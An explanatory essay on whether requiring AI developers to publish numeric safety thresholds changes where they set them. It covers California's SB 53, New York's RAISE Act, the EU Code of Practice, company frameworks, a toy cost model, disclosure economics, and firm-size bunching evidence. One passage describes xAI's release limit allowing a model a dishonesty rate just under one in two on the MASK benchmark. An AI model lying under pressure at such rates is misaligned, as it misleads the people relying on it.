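# Does making AI developers state numeric safety thresholds change where they set them?

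## Which thresholds do AI developers state, and who requires it?

In AI governance, a safety threshold is a stated level of some quantity or ability at which a duty or promised action begins. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies that link each threshold to the safeguards the company promises once a model reaches it. Legislators also use thresholds, mainly to decide which companies a law covers. A threshold is strict if models cross it early, so that safeguards come on often, and lax if they cross it late or never.

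The first safety frameworks, from 2023 onward, were voluntary. California now requires the largest developers to publish how they set their thresholds, New York will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice on the subject. A company that has to show its threshold to regulators, rivals and courts may choose a different one than it would in private, particularly if it has to give a number. Whether this happens depends partly on what the rules require developers to state, and they require fairly little.

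### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to *SB 53*, a September 2025 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's July 2025 analysis, also titled *SB 53*, compares the compute threshold with the one in the EU's AI Act, which sets 10^25 operations as the default threshold for a model with "systemic risk". It also quotes the state's expert working group, which thought compute was best suited to being an inexpensive first filter for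 companies that may deserve a closer look. Developers can count operations with some confidence, but the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, collects many capability thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry when its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let novices, meaning people with only basic training in a relevant technical field, make a biological or chemical threat that is already known. OpenAI measures this assistance against the tools available in 2021. Its framework bars the release of such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

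A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its size. The purest example would be a limit on expected deaths per year. Among the AI rules, the closest is SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition gives numbers for the harm but not for its probability, so one honest analyst could read "foreseeable and material" as one chance in a hundred and another could read it as one in a million.

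It also matters who sets the threshold. Regulators set the 10^26 compute figure, which is the same for every developer, while OpenAI sets its own "High" level. SB 53 uses both kinds. The legislature's compute figure, together with a revenue test, determines which companies must publish a framework. Each company then chooses the capability thresholds in its framework, which are harder to set than a compute figure.

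### From a promise in Seoul to a duty in California

In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies on how they evaluate their models for severe risks and contain those risks. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies and found capability thresholds in nine of them. It found none in the policies of Cohere, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Naver. The commitments are voluntary, and a signatory that publishes a thin policy, or none, risks only embarrassment.

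SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and made part of this practice a legal duty. According to the enacted text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The second is "defining and assessing thresholds" that the developer uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The section does not require thresholds to be numeric or specify how strict they should be. Read literally, it may not even require a developer to publish its thresholds, since the developer could describe its approach to defining them without stating them. A company that described an expert panel and the evidence the panel weighs could fairly argue that it had complied.

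The committee had sought to require more, and in July 2025 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments built around thresholds. To explain the reasoning, the committee's July analysis cites two voluntary disclosures. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning" level for cyberattack capability, and OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Committee staff thought such statements more informative than descriptions of test procedures. They also argued that outside experts could check the companies' reports by testing models against the same thresholds, though this works only where a threshold is precise enough for an outsider to apply.

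| | July 2025 committee text | Text that became law |
|---|---|---|
| Published document | The thresholds themselves, and how the developer will assess whether a model has reached them | How the developer "approaches" defining and assessing thresholds |
| Response | The actions the developer will take at each threshold | How the developer approaches applying mitigations |
| Report at each model release | Whether the model has reached a threshold, and what the developer did about it | Summaries of the risk assessments and of their results |
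| First crossing of a threshold | A "critical safety incident", which the developer reports to the Attorney General within 15 days | No such category of incident |
| Outside check | Yearly independent audit from 2030 | None |

Most of this was gone by September. The committee's second analysis attributes the narrowing to an effort "to address opposition concerns" and lists what was removed, including the audits and several kinds of reportable incident. The loss of the audits matters here because they included the provision aimed most directly at vague wording. Under the July text, auditors would have had to report any instance where a developer had not stated its protocol clearly enough for anyone to determine whether it had complied.

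A developer must still have an approach to thresholds and publish it, follow its own framework (with civil penalties if it does not), and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, although statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. The summaries that accompany a new model might show that a threshold has been crossed, but no one has to announce it as a crossing. Even the July version did not require a number. A developer could have stated its threshold in words, provided that it was the threshold it really used.

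The July design also awkwardly listed the first crossing of a company's own threshold alongside the theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) and harm from a catastrophe. A developer with a strict threshold would have reported crossings sooner and more often than one with a lax threshold.

### New York, Brussels and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In the January print of that amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the compute and revenue tests match California's, and the clause on thresholds is nearly word for word the same. But the sentence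 introducing that clause requires a New York developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, while California's requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them. Perhaps a regulator could use "in detail" to insist on seeing the thresholds. Using it to require a number would be a stretch, even though the amendment's findings call for "standardized, and objective disclosures".

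California dropped its audit requirement, but Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of the state laws.

The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest toward requiring measurable thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing the Code, and that signatories then supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, a signatory defines risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. It must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add other metrics, such as estimates of risk. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be above what the model has reached.

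Tiers of this kind feed into a risk acceptance criterion, an upper limit on risk that a planned activity must be shown to meet. The developer places the model in a tier by its measured capability, considers the safeguards, leaves a margin for error, and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The rule that at least one tier must be unreached prevents a developer from listing only tiers its model has already passed, but the developer still decides how much higher the next tier is. A tier can also be measurable without being numeric, for example if a model reaches it by completing a specified laboratory task. The Code still calls for a threshold that can be tested, and neither state's legislation does.

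Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) counts three serious federal proposals, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The July version of Trahan's bill covered only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At the end of November, Trahan had published a summary of the revised bill but not its full text.

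The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is the most relevant to numeric thresholds, but it is still a discussion draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on what goes into developing them. A company could hardly state a limit on a growth rate without giving a figure. However, most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, and it has one Republican backer.

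### Few numbers, many adjectives

No rule in force in the United States requires developers to state a numeric threshold and, unsurprisingly, few do. METR noted that two of the twelve policies, those of xAI and Magic, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, "unlike most others". Even Magic, which develops coding models, described the capability levels in its policy as "high-level" and "illustrative" and promised detailed tests later.

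xAI (2025) stated the plainest numbers, setting two conditions for deploying a model in its framework dated December 30, 2025. First, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal set of benign and restricted biology and chemistry questions, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Second, the model's dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's response to a neutral question with its response under pressure to lie.

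Both limits are numeric, but they show how little a number can guarantee. Under the dishonesty limit, a model could lie in 49 of every 100 test cases and still be released. The query limit looks much stricter, but it measures how well the safeguards work, not what the model knows. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the framework with the same two limits, calls them "near-meaningless" because meeting them is little evidence that a model is safe. That seems right for the dishonesty limit. The query limit is a better idea, but its value depends entirely on the questions, which only the company and its partners know, and an answer rate on easy, obviously dangerous requests means something different from one on carefully disguised requests.

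The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, 2026 no longer contains either number. It adopts the vocabulary of the EU Code. The company now applies "risk acceptance criteria" to each risk, reviews "risk tiers" and adds safety margins, but the framework gives no value for any of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of companies by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds".

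Most developers state their thresholds in words rather than numbers. In the versions METR collected in December 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Google DeepMind's was uplift to actors with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Microsoft's scale for the same weapons runs from low to critical, and its levels differ in who gets the help (an expert with a doctorate, a science graduate, someone with little skill) and in whether it amounts to "some assistance" or "meaningful uplift".

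Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework as offering "important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier risk is still immature. This argument has some merit, because a score on a fixed test becomes outdated as models improve and better tests appear, and a developer that commits to the wrong benchmark has a precise threshold for the wrong thing. But with a qualitative threshold, two people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model's help was "meaningful", and when a company sets its own threshold, its own staff make the final decision.

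Thresholds stated in words vary in how loose they are. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, so the spread of other companies' chatbots cannot make its threshold harder to meet. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, has the same effect. Meta based its thresholds on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which could become harder to satisfy as other tools improve, depending on how Meta reads "uniquely". Readers can learn a fair amount about strictness from such phrases, but they cannot predict when a company will decide that a model has crossed its threshold.

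### How the twelve frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI have made the most systematic attempt to grade these documents. In December 2025 they scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each score, the researchers recorded the supporting quotation and their reasons.

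The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The researchers also calculated that a framework combining the highest-scoring published commitments on each criterion would score 54%.

The composite scores lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, the part most relevant to thresholds because it covers risk tolerances and their indicators. It reaches only 39% there, against a median of 17%, so companies have little good practice to copy. On governance it reaches 75%, against a median of 20%, so a company could improve a great deal by copying its peers. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. The researchers object that thresholds often rest on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, whether in numbers or in prose.

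Stelling and colleagues want a company to first state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then pick a measurable indicator of risk, such as a test score, and a measurable indicator of how well its safeguards work. The company would commit to pausing development or deployment if the risk indicator reached a certain level and the safeguard indicator did not reach a matching one. By this standard, xAI's limit on restricted queries was a safeguard indicator with no stated tolerance behind it. The researchers argue that without a stated tolerance, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have nothing to examine. Stating the tolerance also makes any later weakening visible, which the researchers count as an advantage but which gives developers a reason not to state it.

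The absolute scores deserve some caution. Some of the researchers had proposed the framework behind the benchmark, and it holds a young industry to the high standards of industries with decades of accidents behind them. The researchers also note that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, that scoring involves judgment, and that a company may do more or less than it writes down. The 54% composite is less open to the objection that the standard is unfair, because each commitment in it was published by a developer. On whether developers put measurable limits on risk, the finding that all twelve score below 25% is consistent with the text of their thresholds.

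So a duty to state thresholds, and still more a duty to state them as numbers, would reach companies that mostly work with adjectives and have wide discretion over them. There are five things it could change:

- The level. A developer might set a published threshold higher or lower than the one it would have used in private.
- The wording. It might replace a figure with a phrase such as "meaningful uplift", or sharpen a phrase into something an outsider can test.
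- The metric. It might keep a number but attach it to a different test, one that its models pass comfortably or one that says little about danger.
- The product. Where a regulator has fixed the number, as with 10^26 operations, a company might alter the model, or the way it trains the model, to stay underneath.
- The willingness to declare a crossing. With the threshold itself untouched, a developer might become slower to conclude that a model has reached it, or might announce a crossing early to be on the safe side.

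## What does a developer gain or lose by setting its threshold higher or lower?

Safeguards cost a developer money and can delay a release, so a developer that considered nothing else would set a lax threshold that rarely required them. If it has to publish the threshold, customers, journalists and regulators can criticize the threshold as too lax. Fines also affect the choice, though not always in the direction a legislator would want. A small model helps show how these pressures combine.

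### A small model and an invented example

Let t be the height of the threshold, so that a higher t is laxer. The developer chooses the t that makes this total smallest:

total cost = p(t) × S + v × R(t) + p(t) × q × F

Here p(t) is the chance that the developer's next model crosses the threshold, which falls as t rises, and S is the cost of the safeguards that a crossing triggers. R(t) is the damage that criticism can do to the developer's reputation, which rises as the threshold gets laxer. The factor v is the share of this criticism that the developer faces, which is 0 if the threshold is private and 1 if outsiders can see it and judge it properly. The share of crossings that lead to a fine is q, and F is the size of the fine. The developer adds up its expected losses from safeguards, criticism and fines, and picks the threshold with the smallest total.

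Suppose a developer must pay 100 for safeguards if its next model crosses the threshold it sets. In this invented example, the model has a 60% chance of crossing a strict threshold, a 30% chance of crossing a middle one and a 5% chance of crossing a lax one. The developer's expected cost is therefore 60, 30 or 5, so in private it chooses the lax threshold.

Now suppose the developer has to publish its choice. Criticism adds nothing to the developer's total if the threshold is strict, 10 if it is in the middle and 40 if it is lax. The totals become 60, 40 and 45, so the developer moves to the middle threshold. It would choose the strict one only if criticism were more than three times as harsh, because going from strict to middle saves 30 in safeguards and adds only 10 in criticism.

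| Situation | Strict | Middle | Lax | Developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 60 | 30 | 5 | Lax |
| Published | 60 | 40 | 45 | Middle |
| Published, but outsiders can only half judge it | 60 | 35 | 25 | Lax |
| Published, full criticism, plus fines | 75 | 47.5 | 46.25 | Lax |
| Private, but the developer bears some of the harm | 60 | 50 | 75 | Middle |

A small drop in the harm from criticism is enough to undo the effect of publication. If outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is strict, and criticism therefore does the developer only half as much harm, the developer again does better with the lax threshold. It goes back to the lax threshold once that harm falls below five-sixths of its full level.

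Outsiders have trouble judging real thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), they are often impossible to compare or audit, so a company can defend the speed of its releases while claiming commitments similar to its competitors'. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) writes that Meta's framework required a model to have all the abilities a threat scenario needs before safeguards applied, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when only some were present. Two similar models could therefore fall on opposite sides of similar-sounding thresholds.

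Numeric thresholds would be easier to compare, but readers would still need some idea of what a good number is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. If experienced regulators differ by a factor of 100,000, a newspaper reader will struggle to judge whether an AI company's figure is too high.

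### Why a fine can favor a lax threshold

Suppose outsiders can judge the threshold after all, and a regulator fines the developer 50 in half of all crossings because the safeguards came late or fell short of what the framework promised. The developer still pays for the safeguards, so the fine adds 25 to the expected cost of each crossing. The totals rise to 75, 47.5 and 46.25, and the lax threshold has the lowest total by 1.25.

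The margin is narrow because of the particular numbers used here, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. The developer pays the fine only if its model crosses the threshold, so the fine works like an increase in the cost of safeguards from 100 to 125. A developer can avoid most of that increase by choosing a threshold its models seldom cross. In this example, any expected fine above 20 per crossing would undo the effect of publication.

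Laws like California's, which penalize a developer for breaking its own framework, give developers a reason to set higher thresholds, because they then have fewer occasions to break their promises. This incentive disappears if a developer is confident that it can always deliver the safeguards on time, but few companies could be that confident about safeguards they have not built yet.

### When the developer bears some of the harm

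The example has so far assumed that the developer loses nothing when a model without safeguards does damage. If the developer instead expects to lose 0 from such damage with the strict threshold, 20 with the middle one and 70 with the lax one, the totals in the private case become 60, 50 and 75, so it chooses the middle threshold even in the private case.

It is hard to measure how publication affects where a company sets its threshold. A company with a moderate published threshold may have responded to critics, or it may have used the same threshold privately for years. Only a comparison with what it did before publication, or with a similar company that did not have to publish, could show which explanation is right.

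*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. It assumes that the provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct reputational loss from them. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, damage the firms' reputations or bring regulatory penalties, so the firms invest in safety themselves or pay the provider for more safety training. The provider therefore cares about accidents only because its customers do. This account is reasonable for everyday accidents, which customers notice and complain about, but it is less useful for understanding a catastrophe that no customer has seen before.

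Each developer probably bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole sector, which gives each company some reason to leave the caution to others. It also says developers are unlikely to be liable for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because causation is hard to establish. In the example, if the developer bears less than half of the losses of 20 and 70, it returns to the lax threshold. The total also leaves out harm to everyone else, so a threshold that is sensible for the company may still be too lax for society.

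### What the example leaves out

The example leaves out that a developer has to detect a crossing, and tests can miss an ability that a model has or suggest one that it lacks. The developer also needs to add safeguards only if it declares a crossing. Suppose it publishes the middle threshold but uses an easy test, so that the chance of a declared crossing falls from 30% to 5%. Its total is then 15, with 5 for safeguards and 10 for criticism. This is far below any of the published totals in the table, even though the threshold itself has not changed.

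Koessler and colleagues see a version of this problem with risk thresholds, which give companies a reason to understate risk. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate different steps of a biological attack, so that no single assessor controls the final figure. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI companies with banks, which tend to game the stress tests that regulators use to check their finances.

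Publishing details of the tests might help. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies disclose certain details if they use benchmarks to show compliance: how hard the questions are, whether they checked for test questions in the training data, and when they last updated the test. The paper acknowledges that companies would still design tests strategically, but academics and competitors could then challenge the tests. Secret or random tests might also help.

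A developer can also get around a published threshold by revising it. It could publish the strict threshold, avoid criticism for now, and switch to the lax one only when a model is about to cross. It would have a 60% chance of facing the 40 in criticism, plus a 5% chance of paying 100 for safeguards because the model crosses even the lax threshold. Its expected loss is 29, compared with 40 for a middle threshold that it means to keep. This works only if people forgive broken promises fairly easily. If switching brought more than about 58 in criticism, rather than 40, the developer would lose less with the honest middle threshold.

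Competition can raise S, the cost of safeguards. If a rival is about to release a similar model without them, a developer that delays its own release loses customers. Ayobami points to a clause in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer reached or came close to a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Ayobami finds this understandable for a company under commercial pressure, but objects that it makes safety decisions "reactive and strategic".

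Koessler and colleagues notice a similar problem when each developer counts only the risk that its model adds to what competitors' models will soon create. Each company may then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Competition could also reward stricter thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that explicit thresholds encourage rigorous testing, and that developers who have to demonstrate safety might compete to do it well. In that case a strict threshold would attract business customers. This seems plausible for risks those customers bear themselves, if they can tell a strict threshold from a lax one.

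Finally, a developer may want to commit itself. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide after the fact that a risk is acceptable, and that a threshold set in advance can prevent such motivated reasoning. Executives who worry about their own future judgment, or about a product team under deadline, might welcome that. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability exposure of responsible developers. The model includes neither benefit. If the strict threshold brought the developer extra trust, discipline or legal protection worth more than 20 compared with the middle one, it would become the best published choice for the developer.

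### Does silence count as bad news?

In the model, somebody makes the developer publish its threshold. A well-known result that economists call unraveling suggests that this compulsion may be unnecessary, because companies with good news will publish it and everyone will assume the worst about the rest.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. The seller cannot lie but can keep quiet. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the true number.

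Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and may conceal them but not misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. Since a rational buyer's estimates are right on average and none is too low, none can be too high either, and the buyer reaches the same estimate as under full disclosure. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

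If this applied to AI, a company that refused to state a threshold would look as bad as the worst company in the industry. The record so far does not fit that prediction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index in which 14 developers averaged 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about how they reduce them. The index is now old and covers much more than thresholds, but the scores show that not all of these developers felt compelled to reveal everything.

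A company chooses its threshold, so a careless company can write down the same strict threshold as a careful one. The number of apples in a box is different, because the seller can't change it by writing a label and anyone can count the apples later. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) formalizes this difference. Under verifiable disclosure, what a sender can say depends on the truth, whereas under "cheap talk" every sender can say the same things whatever the truth is. A threshold that nobody enforces is close to cheap talk. It becomes more informative if the company has to follow it and outsiders can check whether it did.

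Vague wording makes a promise harder to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient cannot verify because nobody has defined "best". A promise to act once a model gives "meaningful uplift" is hard to check for the same reason.

The theory also requires the seller to know the facts. *Certification Design with Common Values* summarizes the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 result that if some sellers do not know the quality of their goods, sellers of poor goods can stay silent and pass for uninformed. Likewise, *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unraveling fails when buyers do not know how much evidence the seller has and the seller cannot prove that it has no more. This is probably the best explanation for developers' silence about numeric risk. Since developers rarely define a risk tolerance, a company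 that states no probability of disaster can credibly say that it has never worked one out.

Readers also need to be suspicious of silence, and many people are not suspicious enough. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could disclose or withhold information about a number. They disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest, but without repeated feedback, many receivers failed to infer that withheld information was probably unfavorable. Readers of safety frameworks get very little feedback, because catastrophes are rare and companies seldom reveal later what they left out.

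Even suspicious readers have limited time. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can absorb only a few facts, there is an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favorable ones. A developer with dozens of test results and a busy audience might likewise report only its best results.

Disclosure can also cost too much. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure can be an equilibrium only if the cost of disclosing never exceeds the value that the information implies, and that partial disclosure may be possible even then. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews several other reasons for silence, two of which seem especially relevant to AI. A seller with good results today may fear having to disclose worse ones later. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Cigarette makers, for example, avoided discussing long-term harm even if their own brand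 was less harmful than others. Similarly, an AI company that published a limit of, say, a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty event would draw attention both to its caution and to the possibility that its product might kill people.

Requiring disclosure can create bad incentives. Dranove and Jin note that a drug company that has to publish every finding about side effects might run fewer studies, and that hospital report cards can encourage hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. Similarly, an AI developer might test less, or improve on the published measure and neglect the others.

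### A threshold as a warranty

Another model in Grossman's paper fits thresholds better. A buyer cannot easily check how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer to pay if it does. A full warranty covers the whole difference in value between a working car and a broken one, so the buyer no longer has to care about quality. This costs a seller of reliable cars relatively little, so buyers suspect that any seller who offers less has poor cars. In equilibrium, even a seller of poor cars offers a full warranty.

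A safety framework is a promise to act if a certain event happens. The developer usually runs the test that detects the event. The people a dangerous model would harm may never have been the developer's customers, in which case they cannot punish it for a weak promise by refusing to buy.

A strict threshold is a small burden for a careful developer, but also for one whose models are not very capable. Suppose a lagging developer has a 10%, 5% or 1% chance of crossing the strict, middle or lax threshold. Its published totals are 10, 15 and 41, so it chooses the strict threshold, which has the lowest total. Readers might then mistake its weak models for caution. The evidence for this is mixed at best, since Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver stated no capability thresholds. Perhaps critics watch these companies less closely, in which case they gain little by publishing a strict threshold.

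### Predictions

If these incentives matter in practice, several patterns should appear in the evidence from AI and from other industries:

- Companies that have to publish a threshold should make it stricter if outsiders can compare it with a common standard. If outsiders cannot judge it, the level should barely change.
- Publication should have less effect on companies that already expect to bear most of the harm, because they have reason to avoid a lax threshold in private.
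- When the law penalizes companies for breaking their own promises, they should choose laxer thresholds or vaguer words. Stricter and more precise thresholds after such a law would count against the model.
- A company that cannot easily relax its published threshold should look for an easier test, so its reported results should improve faster than its actual safety.
- Thresholds should be strictest when models are far from reaching them, and companies should loosen them as their models get close, unless revision is costly.
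- When one company relaxes its safeguards, its closest competitors should become more likely to do the same.
- If a regulator fixes the threshold, companies can only change their products or their own size. An unusual number should end up just on the cheaper side, a pattern that economists call bunching, as long as staying there costs less than complying.
- Developers should be quick to declare a crossing when the safeguards are ready and cheap, and may even apply them as a precaution when they cannot rule a crossing out. They should be slower when declaring a crossing would delay an important release.
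- Without a legal duty, most companies should keep unflattering numbers to themselves and pay little for their silence.

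## What do firms do when a regulator publishes the number?

Companies that cannot move a regulator's threshold can still hire fewer people or change a product's recipe to stay on the cheaper side of it. Economists have studied these responses closely because firms on both sides of the threshold leave records. Their evidence applies most directly to rules with a fixed figure, such as the compute thresholds in AI law, but it also gives some idea of how much effort a company will make to avoid a duty.

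### Notches and bunching

A notch is a threshold where going over by even a tiny amount brings a sudden jump in cost or duty. In *Bunching*, a research review, Kleven (2016) distinguishes notches from kinks, where the cost starts rising at a different rate but doesn't jump. An ordinary income tax bracket is a kink, because someone who earns a dollar above the limit pays the higher rate on that dollar alone. If the higher rate applied to the person's whole income, the limit would be a notch, and the extra dollar could cost hundreds of dollars.

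Suppose a law imposes duties on every firm with 100 or more employees, complying costs $100,000 a year, and a firm loses $20,000 in annual profit for each employee it does without. A firm that would otherwise have 102 employees loses $60,000 a year by staying at 99, so it stays below 100. A firm that would otherwise have 110 would lose $220,000, so it complies. As a result, firms that would otherwise be just above the threshold bunch just below it.

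Nobody can see how large a firm would have been without the law, so economists estimate it from the firms that the law hardly affects. They sort firms into narrow size bands and set aside the bands near the threshold. They then fit a smooth curve to the remaining bands, use it to work out how many firms the missing bands should contain, and compare this with the actual count. In the invented example, the numbers might look like this:

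| Employees | Firms expected | Firms counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–89 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 90–94 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 95–99 | 90 | 126 | +36 |
| 100–104 | 80 | 44 | −36 |
| 105–109 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 110–114 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The number of firms falls by 10 from each size band to the next, except around the threshold. The band just below it has 36 more firms than the trend predicts, an excess of 40%, and the band just above has 36 fewer. The trend predicts about 18 firms at each exact size below the threshold, so the excess is as large as if every firm within about two employees of the threshold had moved under it. Most of the 80 firms expected in the band above stayed there. Some may find it hard to shrink, and others may not have noticed the law.

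This method assumes that the curve would have been smooth without the threshold and that firms far from the threshold ignore it. The second assumption can fail because the threshold may lead a firm to give up on growing and stop at 80 employees, well short of 99. The method also counts firms by their recorded size, and a firm can change its record without changing anything else.

### French companies with 49 employees

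Many French labor laws begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, including duties on dialogue with staff, profit sharing and accounting (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*). In most countries, the number of firms falls steadily as firm size rises. According to a summary on a London School of Economics blog, this pattern breaks in France at exactly 50 employees, with a smaller break at ten, where some less severe rules start.

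Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these rules cost. They fitted an economic model to the distribution of firm sizes and used it to calculate what the economy would look like without the rules. They concluded that the rules cost a firm as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would, and cost the country 3.4% of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained, while workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat less.

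The range is wide, and it was wider in a 2013 draft, in which Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1% of GDP with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones. French firms clearly cluster at 49 employees, but the size of the national loss depends heavily on what one assumes about wages. The estimate also covers the effects of the rules as a whole, including those on firms far above 50 employees, and not just the loss from clustering.

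The peak at 49 may also include firms that kept hiring but reported fewer employees than they had. Askenazy and colleagues found that a significant proportion of companies deliberately under-report their workforce. The Institut des politiques publiques (IPP), which published their work, says the peak appears in the headcounts that companies put on their tax returns. It therefore urges caution about cost estimates that assume companies near the threshold obey the law, and calls for more direct monitoring.

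A company with 53 employees that reports 49 has not cut any jobs, so the damage to the economy is smaller than the peak suggests. But the company has broken the law, and its employees lose rights they are owed. Whichever explanation accounts for more of the peak, it is hard to see how the clustering itself benefits the public. Any benefit comes from the firms that pass 50 and comply, because their employees get a say and a share of profits. Expressing the cost of the rules as a tax on labor leaves out these benefits.

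### American companies under $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to attest to them. Small companies complained about the cost, which a widely cited industry estimate put at about 0.5% of revenue for the average multibillion-dollar company and close to 3% for some small ones. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave companies more time to comply if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. The SEC extended the delay several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor requirement.

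Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, asked whether companies stayed small to keep the exemption. According to the April 2008 draft, they used 6,946 yearly observations of companies worth $150 million or less. They compared exempt companies with similar companies already over the $75 million line, both before the law (1999 to 2001) and after the first delay (2003 to 2005). The companies already over the line make a good comparison because it no longer mattered much to them. Until December 2005, they could leave that group only if their revenue and float both fell below $25 million for two years in a row.

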